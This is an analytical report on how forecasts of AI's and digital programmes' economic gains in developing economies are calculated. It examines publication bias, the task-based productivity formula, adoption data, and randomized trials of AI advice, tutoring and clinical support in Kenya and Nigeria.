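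For digital programmes, high estimates are often selected after the study is finished. An analyst estimates gains for several countries, and the headline gives the highest, as in the GSMA's "up to 13%". The highest of seven estimates is likely to have the largest upward error, even if the seven are right on average.

A second kind of selection makes the record look better than it is. Governments seldom pay to evaluate a programme they have cancelled, and a system that nobody used leaves little to measure. Flyvbjerg and Bester think their own data understate the problem because well-run projects keep and release better records. Bihar's payment reform and Jharkhand's reconciliation both ended within months, and good evidence on them exists largely because researchers already had trials under way when the policies began. Promising cases also get more attention. UNDP took its adoption curves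 from systems such as UPI and Pix, and the Bangladesh trial recruited families who already had a relative in the city to send them money.

### From a trial to a national programme

Forecasts that take the gain per user from published trials are subject to another selection effect. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) measured it for "nudges", small changes such as a clearer letter or a reminder. The paper compared 26 trials from academic journals with all 126 comparable trials by two units that design nudges for government agencies in the United States. On average, the academic nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the government ones.

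The gap comes largely from small samples and selective publication. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each treated group, against about 10,000 in the government trials. With so few people, a result had to be around 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 1.4 points, a trial could reach that level only when chance roughly tripled the measured effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without significant results had about a one-in-ten chance of reaching a journal, so the published trials were mostly those in which chance had inflated the effect. Their working paper attributed the whole gap to this selection, but the version published in 2022, also titled *RCTs to scale*, attributes about 70 percent to it and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, such as their topics.

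Most of the shrinkage therefore came from academic studies overstating the effects, so a forecast that takes its gain per user from a small study may be too high. The nudge data can't show what happens when a programme changes prices or wages. The Andhra Pradesh trial was large enough to show this, and most of the gain it found came through private employers, which a small trial would have missed. Expanding a programme can also cancel a gain, for instance when shops only take customers from each other.

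Who runs the programme also matters. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) uses 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme, such as cash transfers, bed nets and microfinance, to examine how well one study predicts another of the same kind. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, and Vivalt's published article (2020) reports that this holds after adjusting for sample size. National digital programmes are nearly always run by governments, so trials run by charities or researchers will tend to overstate their effects.

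In Vivalt's data, one study correctly predicted the direction of another study's effect only 67 percent of the time for the typical programme and outcome, compared with 50 percent by chance. Collins, in *Generalisability*, gives the figure in the published article as 61 percent. The typical error in predicting the size of an effect was more than twice the average effect. Prediction worked well in a few cases. Studies of the effects of bed nets on malaria, cash transfers on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance agreed on the direction at least 90 percent of the time. For microfinance and financial training, prediction was barely better than chance for most outcomes.

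Those differences matter for digital forecasts. Text-message reminders work in much the same way everywhere, but the effects of financial services depend on what people can do with the money, which varies greatly between a Kenyan market town and a remote Ugandan village. The forecast by Manyika and colleagues depended on the effects of financial services carrying over across 159 countries. Small digital services with one simple job, such as Telangana's phone calls to farmers, are a safer basis for a forecast.

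### Can experts predict the results?

Since one study predicts another so poorly, a planner might ask experts instead. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts for the 100 projects that researchers posted on a prediction website between 2020 and 2024. Results are available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were only slightly more accurate than non-academics.

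Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* included trials of treatments such as psychotherapy and job-skills training in Kenya, Jordan, Sweden and the United States, and 863 academic experts predicted their effects. Only 65 percent of individual experts could pick the better of two policies for a given outcome. Averaging a group's forecasts gave better answers than asking one person, and it is a cheap improvement on the usual practice of commissioning a single consultancy.

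These experts had an easier task than anyone forecasting GDP, because they were predicting the effect of a defined treatment on known people over a short period. They still guessed too high because they had mostly seen published trials, a problem that recurs throughout the digital cases. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess the average effect of the government nudges, and the median guess was 4 percentage points, almost three times the true 1.4. People who worked on nudges for a living gave a median of 1.95, and they were more likely to have seen the trials that never reached a journal.

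## How are forecasts of AI's gains in developing economies calculated?

Recent forecasts of what AI will add to GDP over about ten years run from 0.4 percent for sub-Saharan Africa to almost 24 percent for Africa as a whole. Including North Africa in the second figure explains little of the difference. The largest figures come from estimating AI's value to the whole world and assigning one region a share. The smallest come from identifying which work tasks AI would make cheaper.

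### Shares of a world total

AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035, according to the African Development Bank's press release *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025). The figure comes from a study by the consulting firm Bazara Tech. Extracts from the report, the African Development Bank's *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* (2025), show that it is the difference between two projections of GDP in 2035, $4.23 trillion on the current path and $5.23 trillion with AI. That is a 24 percent increase, or about two extra percentage points of growth every year for a decade.

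The $1 trillion is 4 percent of a "global AI dividend", so the dividend must be about $25 trillion. Africa now produces less than 3 percent of world output, so the forecast assumes that Africa's share of the gains will exceed its share of output. The forecast also assumes that data, computing power, skills, public trust and capital all improve together. In the bank's "drift" scenario, where pilot projects never grow, Africa gets 1 percent of the dividend, or $250 billion, which is still 6 percent of GDP.

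McKinsey's estimate for Africa is far smaller. *Leading, not lagging*, published in May 2025, estimates that using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at scale could create $61 billion to $103 billion of economic value, equivalent to 2 or 3 percent of Africa's current GDP. The two studies can be compared most closely on health. The African Development Bank expects health and life sciences to receive 7 percent of the total gain it forecasts, or $70 billion. In McKinsey's *Africa's gen AI potential*, the figures for healthcare and pharmaceuticals add up to between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion. The bank counts all kinds of AI and a larger economy in 2035, but those differences would have to explain why its figure is more than 20 times as large.

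India's main estimate of AI's gains is based on a growth target. *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), from the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, compares GDP in 2035 if growth stays at 5.7 percent ($6.6 trillion) with GDP if growth reaches the 8 percent the government hopes for ($8.3 trillion). It projects that the use of AI across industries will close 30 to 35 percent of the $1.7 trillion gap, and that AI-assisted research will close at least another 20 to 30 percent. Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, puts these gains at $500 billion to $600 billion and $280 billion to $475 billion, which together equal 12 to 16 percent of baseline GDP. McKinsey supplied analysis for the report, and two of its partners or researchers sat on the expert council. The low end, 11.8 percent before rounding, happens to match the gain that McKinsey's researchers projected in 2016 for digital finance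 in India.

NITI Aayog also writes that AI "is expected to add" $17 trillion to $26 trillion to the world economy over the next decade, and that India could capture 10 to 15 percent of that gain. It cites a 2023 McKinsey report, *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, and so presents a potential gain as an expected one.

Global totals of this size are hard to reconcile with growth models. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an IMF model of the world economy that accounts for each country's exposure to AI, preparedness for it and access to it. An article published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that AI raises world GDP over ten years by nearly 4 percent in the model's high scenario and by 1.3 percent in the low one. If the world economy reached $175 trillion by 2035, 4 percent of it would be $7 trillion, well below $25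 trillion.

### Sales of AI are not gains from AI

Some of the most repeated figures are forecasts of market size, meaning what customers will pay for AI products, rather than of economic gains. In 2025, UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) projected that the global AI market would reach $4.8 trillion by 2033. If a Kenyan hospital pays a foreign company $1,000 for software that reads X-rays, the market grows by $1,000. Kenya's GDP grows only if the hospital treats more patients or spends less on something else, and the gain could be worth $5,000 or nothing.

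Investment figures can also be mistaken for forecasts of economic gains. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an IMF study of sub-Saharan Africa, cites a projection that five large technology companies will spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is a cost, and most of it will be spent outside developing countries.

The table lists the main figures. The last row comes from the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), which announced the bank's annual flagship report.

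| Forecast | Figure | Share of GDP | Horizon | Made by, or paid for by | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Development Bank, 2025 | Up to $1 trillion, Africa | 24% | 2035 | Bazara Tech, for the bank | Potential estimate |
| NITI Aayog, September 2025 | $780 billion to $1,075 billion, India | 12–16% | 2035 | Indian government, with McKinsey | Potential estimate, set against a growth target |
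| McKinsey, May 2025 | $61 billion to $103 billion, Africa | 2–3%, as "economic value" | When used at scale | McKinsey | Potential estimate |
| Cerutti and colleagues, April 2025 | High scenario, all regions | 2.7% in low-income countries, 3.0–3.5% in emerging markets | Ten years | IMF staff | Growth scenario |
| Schindler and colleagues, July 2026 | Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.4–4% | Ten years | IMF staff | Low end: current conditions. High end: potential estimate |
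| UNCTAD, 2025 | $4.8 trillion, world | None | 2033 | UNCTAD | Market size |
| World Bank, August 2026 | AI could boost 16.2% of jobs in developing countries and puts 4.5% at risk | None | None | World Bank | Count of exposed jobs |

### Multiplying tasks

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity use some version of this formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI can do × share of those tasks where it is adopted × average cost saving on those tasks

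"Productivity" here means total factor productivity, as in McKinsey's growth model. The formula has the same structure as the calculation behind most digital forecasts, but it uses exposed tasks instead of payments or benefits.

The best-known low estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu took about 20 percent of the US economy's tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI on 23 percent of those within ten years. Experiments with office workers suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27 percent on average, which works out at 14.4 percent of a task's total cost once equipment and other inputs are included:

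0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. He deliberately counted only the gains from making existing tasks cheaper, leaving out other possible effects such as faster research.

Later studies use the same formula with higher inputs. A BIS bulletin puts several of their estimates at 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, partly because they count more tasks as exposed to AI. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, an OECD paper (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), gives scenarios in which US adoption reaches 23, 40 and 60 percent after ten years, based on how fast electricity, computers and mobile phones spread. Schindler and colleagues cite newer studies in which programmers gained almost 60 percent, about double the savings usually assumed.

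Doubling Acemoglu's figures for exposure and cost savings, and assuming 60 percent adoption, gives a gain of about 6.9 percent over ten years, ten times the original estimate. The exposure and savings figures in the 2024 paper describe the AI of 2023, which was much weaker than today's, so the doubled values are a better starting point. How fast firms will adopt AI is a separate question, and the most important one for poor countries.

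Chaar and colleagues examined each factor in the formula for low-income and lower-middle-income countries. They found no clear evidence that savings per task differ between rich and poor countries. The main problem is adoption. In low-income countries, 59 percent of people have no formal schooling, and virtually none of them use chatbots. Only 47 percent of people have electricity, and a $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs about a quarter of average income. Younger workers take up AI more readily, which might raise adoption in these countries by 5 to 10 percent, but from a very low level. Related OECD work projects gains of 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year for OECD and G20 countries that lack the skills and infrastructure AI requires.

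### Scoring African jobs by American job descriptions

The first factor in the formula depends on an exposure score, which estimates how much AI's abilities overlap with those an occupation requires. Schindler and colleagues used a score that Felten, Raj and Seamans introduced in 2021. It uses US descriptions of what each occupation involves to break the occupation into parts, then compares each part with what AI can do. Scores are high for information work and low for physical work.

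Schindler and colleagues then divided occupations at the median score and counted the upper half as highly exposed. They split that half again by whether a human needs to stay in charge. A judge and a filing clerk both handle documents, but society is unlikely to let software pass sentence, so AI is more likely to help the judge and replace the clerk. Finally, they used International Labour Organization data to count how many people in each country hold each kind of job.

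In sub-Saharan Africa, an estimated 77 percent of jobs had low exposure to AI, compared with about 45 percent in Europe and the Americas. About 10 percent of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa were likely to benefit, and 13 percent were at significant risk of replacement.

The worker counts are reasonably solid, but the calculation makes a weak assumption that a job title means the same work everywhere. An American farmer may spend hours on crop records, equipment finance and weather data, while a farmer with one hectare in Malawi mostly digs, plants and weeds, so the score overstates African exposure. It can also understate exposure, because a secretary in Lagos may do by hand what software already does for a secretary in Ohio, which leaves more routine work to automate. Schindler and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and add that expensive capital could cancel some of the extra gain from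 automating that work. The labour data are also too coarse to separate many occupations.

Splitting occupations at the median also ranks them against each other, so if AI improved at everything at once, the same half would still count as exposed. Such a score is useful for comparing Kenya with France, but poor for tracking how much more work AI can affect over time.

The result also depends heavily on who does the scoring. The World Bank puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, against 14.2 percent in high-income countries. The IMF's figure for sub-Saharan Africa, a poorer group of countries, is 13 percent, close to the World Bank's figure for high-income countries.

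### Why farms and informal shops pull the number down

Farming employs about half of sub-Saharan Africa's workers, and it lowers the forecast through every factor in the formula. Few farm tasks count as exposed, few farmers use AI, and Schindler and colleagues currently estimate that the cost saving in farming is about a third of that in manufacturing, construction and services. Informal trade also lowers the forecast, because a market stall has little paperwork to automate and its owner may lack reliable power.

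The method also weights each sector by its output, not by how many people work in it. African farms produce little per worker, so a gain in farming that helped half the population would get much less than half the weight in the total. A GDP forecast can therefore be low even when AI would help many poor people, and high when the gains come mostly from banks and phone companies.

Schindler and colleagues argue that the usual scores miss what AI does for farmers. A message telling a farmer when to plant improves a decision rather than taking over a task, and the harvest is larger for the same work. This is a good argument against treating farming as unaffected, but the size of the effect still has to be measured.

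The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that low exposure explains only part of developing countries' lag in adopting AI.

### From 0.2 to 4 percent in sub-Saharan Africa

The IMF study of sub-Saharan Africa by Schindler and colleagues gives enough of its assumptions for readers to follow the whole calculation. The researchers applied the formula to each sector of each country's economy, then added up the results, each weighted by the sector's share of output.

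The forecast for current conditions uses adoption figures from Microsoft data, which put AI use in the region below 10 percent. If AI can help with about 23 percent of jobs, and about 9 percent of that work uses it, AI affects roughly 2 percent of the economy. The estimated productivity gain of 0.2 percent over ten years then implies a cost saving of about 10 percent on the affected work. This is only a rough check, because it treats the region as one sector. The equivalent gain is 0.4 percent in South Africa, which has more office jobs, and about 1 percent in Europe and the Americas.

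They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time.

| Step | Adds, in percentage points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 | Jobs and output measured; AI use estimated from Windows devices; exposure scores and cost savings borrowed from elsewhere |
| AI reaches more sectors outside farming | 0.3 | Assumed |
| Adoption rises to about 40 percent | 0.8 | Assumed |
| AI raises farm productivity | 0.8 | Assumed, with support from trials of farm advice |
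| Productivity gain | 2.1 | |
| Firms invest more as productivity rises | 1.9 | Calculated from capital's share of income |
| GDP gain | 4.0 | |

The step from productivity to GDP uses a second formula:

GDP gain = productivity gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

The reasoning is that higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms add equipment and buildings until capital has grown in line with output. For a 2.1 percent productivity gain to raise GDP by 4.0 percent, capital's share of income has to be about 47 percent. With the one-third share that economists often use, GDP would rise by 3.2 percent. National accounts in poor countries often show a high capital share, partly because they count much of what self-employed people earn as profit. If that is the reason here, using 47 percent overstates how much equipment and buildings firms will add.

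The formula also assumes that financing will be available. Schindler and colleagues themselves report that venture capital funding in Africa fell to about $2.2 billion in 2024, and that 84 percent of it went to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

Even the measured inputs are approximate. The formula needs the share of work in which firms use AI tools, but Microsoft's data show how many people use them, adjusted for phones and other devices. A student who asks a chatbot for homework help raises Microsoft's figure without changing the share of work the formula needs.

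Schindler and colleagues call the low figure a "current-conditions diagnostic" and the high one a scenario that depends on policy, so neither is a forecast of what will happen. Governments are likely to quote the high figure, which is nearly half a percentage point of growth a year. With the extra investment included, current conditions account for 0.4 of its total of 4 percentage points, and the rest depends on changes that they assume.

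The formula holds wages and prices constant, though cheaper services could change both, and workers may have trouble moving between sectors. In separate IMF work, such effects are estimated to lower growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year, with wide variation between countries. Schindler and colleagues describe this as limited, but repeated for ten years it would take away about one percentage point, which is a quarter of the high estimate and more than all of the low one.

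### Could growth be far faster?

The World Bank says in its press release that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It gives no GDP figure for this, and its examples are mostly services, such as better medical care and farm advice. If the claim were about income, it would imply very fast growth. An economy growing at 2 percent a year becomes about seven times as large in a century, and doing that in ten years would take growth of 22 percent a year. The report announced in the press release projects much smaller productivity gains from AI in developing economies than in rich ones if exposure and adoption stay as they are.

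Some economists take growth of 20 or 30 percent a year seriously. They argue that growth is now limited because machines need people to work with them. If capital's exponent in the growth equation is a third, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26 percent, because the same workers are spread over more of them. If AI and robots could do all the work, doubling the machines would double output. Suppose each dollar of machines produced 50 cents of output a year and the economy reinvested 60 percent of it. Ignoring wear and tear, output would grow by 30 percent a year for as long as there was energy and material to build more machines.

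The second part of the argument is that AI that makes research discoveries can raise the rate of growth year after year, whereas making a task cheaper raises output once. Schindler and colleagues list this effect on growth as a possibility but leave it out of their estimate.

The task formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs, because it counts a one-time saving on existing work. Its small estimates are therefore not evidence against explosive growth. The main objection to explosive growth is that some work will probably stay slow or hard to automate, which would limit how fast the economy can grow. Building the grid is probably one example in sub-Saharan Africa, where around half the population lacks reliable power. Very fast growth would also start where the machines are, mostly in rich countries and China.

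### Forecasts of lost jobs

Figures for job losses vary as much as those for GDP. NITI Aayog cites an OECD finding that 27 percent of jobs in OECD countries are in occupations at high risk from automation of all kinds. It also cites older studies in which up to 100 million Chinese workers would have to change occupation if automation were fast, and a 2023 World Economic Forum forecast of 83 million jobs lost and 69 million created within five years.

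Most of these numbers are counts of jobs that machines could do, and are a poor guide to whether employers will find it worthwhile to replace workers. Forecasters usually expect less displacement in poor countries because wages are low, so a firm saves less by replacing a worker. That reasoning holds for a $50,000 robot but is much weaker for software, since a $240 annual subscription costs less than a clerk almost anywhere. Clerical workers in poor countries are protected mainly by the limits on what AI can do on its own, and that protection shrinks as AI improves.

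Countries that export office work face a loss that the formula can miss. Suppose a US insurer pays an Indian company to process claims and then switches to AI. The insurer's costs fall, which counts as a productivity gain in the United States, while India loses the export income. If the Indian company adopts the AI first and keeps the contract, India may gain. NITI Aayog expects innovation in technology services to close another 15 to 20 percent of India's growth gap. That forecast depends on Indian companies adopting AI and keeping their contracts, in one of the industries where foreign clients are most likely to replace them with AI.

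## What gains from AI have been measured in developing economies?

Researchers have run randomized trials of AI with business owners and clinics in Kenya and with secondary school students in Nigeria. The students' English and the clinics' medical decisions improved, but the clinics' patients did not recover measurably better. Only the business trial measured income, and it found no detectable change on average. AI use in developing countries is growing from a low level.

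### Who uses AI, and how much?

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 15.4 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global South, roughly the developing countries, used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 27.5 percent in the Global North. By the second quarter, the shares had risen to 16.2 and 28.8 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures.

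Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, and in percentage points it has widened, from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups over that time, so the North's rate has stayed a little under 1.8 times the South's.

| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
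|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Mexico | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 19.1% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| Pakistan | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Bangladesh | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Ethiopia | 6.4% | 7.6% |

The African figures are less precise than they look. Nigeria has the same numbers as eleven other West African countries in every period, and Ethiopia has the same numbers as seven others, including Somalia and Tanzania. Microsoft probably made one estimate for each group of neighbours.

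AI use tends to rise with income per person, but not consistently. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, found that a country with 1 percent more GDP per person has about 0.7 percent more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its use per person. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption* and argued that the relation does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Microsoft's figures also put India slightly ahead of China in AI use, although China is much richer.

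Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a person who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a daily user. Data on Claude give a rough idea of how much people use AI. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that high-income countries use Claude about four times as much per working-age person as middle-income countries do. That ratio is more than twice the one in Microsoft's count of users, which suggests that the average user in a middle-income country also uses AI less often. The comparison is loose, because Claude is one product among many and the country groups differ.

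Anthropic found that work was the most common use of Claude overall, but that coursework was the most common use in the countries with the lowest GDP per person. Counting AI users therefore probably overstates how much AI is used at work, and does so most in the poorest countries, where forecasters have the least other data.

### Connections, languages and costs

Internet access explains part of the gap in AI use between North and South. According to Microsoft, 90.1 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing AI users by people online gives about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its online population kept using AI at the same rate, use would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent, closing a little under half of the gap. This probably overstates the effect of new connections, since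 people still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online. Microsoft also uses internet access to calculate its estimates of AI use, so its method produces some of the link between the two.

The evidence that language affects AI use is weaker than it first appears. Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* says that countries where most people speak a language with little online text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less, even after adjusting for income and internet access. But Malawi's figure for that period is identical to those of Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so it can't be used to measure the effect of Malawi's languages. Better evidence comes from Japan, where use rose from 16.7 to 22.5 percent in about nine months as AI models became much better at Japanese. Better models could similarly increase use among Hindi or Swahili speakers, though people in Japan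 already had the phones, internet connections and money.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that firms' most common reasons for not using AI are a lack of knowledge and high costs. For households, the cost includes a suitable device, and many more people in developing countries own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone.

### Firms and government offices

About 23 percent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026. The ratio between the two countries is almost the same for individuals. The firm figures leave out the informal businesses where most Indians work.

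The *World Development Report* says in one place that AI adoption by firms in developing countries has risen quickly to match the American rate. Elsewhere it says that developing countries still lag, and that the gap is wider for complex uses and between small and large firms. The simplest explanation is that many firms everywhere have tried a chatbot, but fewer in poor countries have reorganized any of their work around AI.

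A firm counts as a user even if its only use of AI is one employee translating emails. If 23 percent of firms used AI for a tenth of their work, and all firms were the same size, AI would affect only 2.3 percent of all firms' work.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work* (2026) surveyed public-sector workers and found that 91 percent of South African respondents used some form of AI, compared with 74 percent in the United States and the European Union and 61 percent in Britain. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers did not weight their samples to match each country's workforce, and they warn that the samples were built differently. Use also fell with age, from 84 percent of respondents under 30 to 66 percent of those over 60, so a younger sample would report higher use for that reason alone.

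### Business advice in Kenya

The table summarises the three trials. Each tested AI as an adviser or tutor, and a person decided what to do with its answers.

| | Business advice, Kenya | English tutoring, Nigeria | Clinic support, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 640 business owners | 800 students | 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4, through Microsoft Copilot | GPT-4o, May 2025 version |
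| Dates | May to November 2023 | Six weeks in mid-2024 | April to July 2025 |
| Main outcome | Revenue and profit | English test | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Average effect | Not detectable | +0.23 standard deviations | Not detectable |
| Measured income? | Yes | No | No |

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited Kenyan owners of small businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes. They gave a random half of the owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which most Kenyans already used. According to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 80 percent of the owners had never used generative AI before.

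The average effect on revenue and profit was too small to distinguish from zero, but the effect differed between stronger and weaker businesses. The published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses were doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while owners who were already doing well may have done more than 15 percent better. The evidence that the two groups differed is stronger than the evidence for either estimate.

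The researchers examined the conversations to find the cause. Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Good judgement about which advice suits a particular shop seems to be scarce, and the adviser didn't provide it.

This matters for forecasts because their estimates of savings per task usually come from experiments with well-defined work, such as writing a document. A weak writer can easily recognise a better document and use what the AI produces, but a business owner who gets five suggestions for raising sales cannot tell as easily which ones are good.

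A forecaster also needs to know the change in total income, which can differ from the average percentage change across businesses. In a hypothetical example, if a weak business earning $100 a month loses 10 percent and a strong one earning $300 gains 15 percent, the average change is 2.5 percent, but their combined income rises by almost 9 percent, from $400 to $435. AI could therefore raise output while making the poorer half of business owners worse off. Some of the strong owners' gain may also have come from taking customers from their neighbours.

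The funders were universities and foundations, with no AI company among them.

### English lessons in Nigeria

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, World Bank researchers De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested AI tutoring in public secondary schools in Edo State. For six weeks, students in their first year of senior secondary school used Microsoft Copilot to practise English after school. Teachers ran the sessions and led the students through their exchanges with the chatbot (Vota, 2025).

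In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, scores in English, the main outcome, rose by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between students). A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Scores on the final test as a whole rose by 0.31 standard deviations, but that test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which students would naturally pick up by using a chatbot for six weeks.

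That is a large effect for six weeks. It came from a program that combined after-school classes, a teacher and a chatbot, so a ministry that only gave students the chatbot shouldn't expect the same result. The *World Development Report* says that AI tutoring has brought meaningful improvements in several countries, which makes it less likely that the Nigerian result was a fluke.

Turning test scores into income requires knowing how much of the gain lasts and how much employers pay for it, and the trial measured neither. If half of the gain lasted, and an extra standard deviation of English raised later earnings by 20 percent, the programme would raise earnings by 2.3 percent. Both assumptions are invented, and the result is proportional to each.

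### A second opinion in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, has twice tested AI Consult, a tool that reads what a clinician types into a patient's record and warns of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) carried out the first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Nearly all of them worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model the tool uses. The study covered almost 40,000 visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

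The second study had a more independent team and a harder test. Most of the researchers came from universities and research institutes, though three worked for Penda. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's basic care. The researchers followed each patient for 14 days and counted treatment failures, as judged by an expert panel.

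Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. The raw shares are misleading because the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the busiest clinic, for example, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may have slightly reduced treatment failures, but a large effect is unlikely.

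The clinicians' decisions did improve. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool had 74 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71 percent higher odds of choosing an appropriate treatment plan. If half of the diagnoses would have been appropriate without AI, 74 percent higher odds would raise that share to about 64 percent.

Decisions could improve without a change in recovery because about 98 percent of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Penda also audits its clinics regularly, so worse-run clinics might gain more from the tool. However, the tool made no measurable difference to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition, or to whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics.

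Running the model cost 4 cents per patient. Patients whose clinicians had the tool received antibiotics that cost about 15 cents less on average, which more than covered the cost of running the model. This comparison excludes the cost of building the software and training staff. The researchers had not planned the cost analysis before the trial, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Rigorous evidence on AI's effects in health care remains rare. The *World Development Report* found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

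### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were released before 2025, although the clinics used an updated version of GPT-4o. Much stronger models are now available. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time that newer models may well beat.

In the clinics, a more accurate model could remove the few bad warnings, but most of the room for improvement was in how clinicians responded to the good ones. The experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20 percent of cases and ignored it in 23 percent. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified in 28 percent of cases.

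The Kenyan business owners might gain more from a new model. It could ask about a shop's costs and customers before making suggestions, and advise against ideas that don't suit the business. It could also do some of the work, such as keeping accounts, so owners would need to use less judgement.

AI already does more of the work itself in software, where the evidence on newer models is strongest. Microsoft reports that AI coding agents were associated with 83,000 merged code changes in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These counts are worldwide, include code that may not be useful, and can't be converted into income. Still, the *World Development Report* finds that middle-income countries are only slightly behind rich ones in AI-related activity on GitHub, so programmers in India or Brazil are well placed to share in any gain.

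### Farms, welfare lists and jobs

The World Bank says that AI is already giving farmers more accurate weather forecasts. A more accurate forecast can increase harvests only if it reaches farmers, they trust it, and they are able to plant earlier or buy different seed. For example, if a forecast reached 40 percent of farmers, half of them trusted it, and a third of those changed what they did, fewer than 7 percent of farmers would act on it. A trial of a forecast service therefore needs to measure harvests or income.

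The *World Development Report* finds that governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly on AI systems that make predictions from data, for tasks such as flood warnings, rather than on chatbots like those in the three trials. One promising use was to identify poor households from their mobile phone records, but the World Bank reviewed an attempt in Bangladesh and concluded that the method was not yet a solution. Missing a poor household would be an exclusion error, like those in Jharkhand.

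Early data on jobs are more reassuring than forecasts of mass displacement. The *World Development Report* finds that employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI, and that ChatGPT has displaced far more jobs in high-income countries than in developing ones. But the exposed sectors include computing and business services, which may have been growing for other reasons, and the data cover only the first few years of a technology that is still improving fast. The report also finds that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially in firms with foreign customers, and this may be an early sign of what comes next.

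### How do the results compare with the forecasts?

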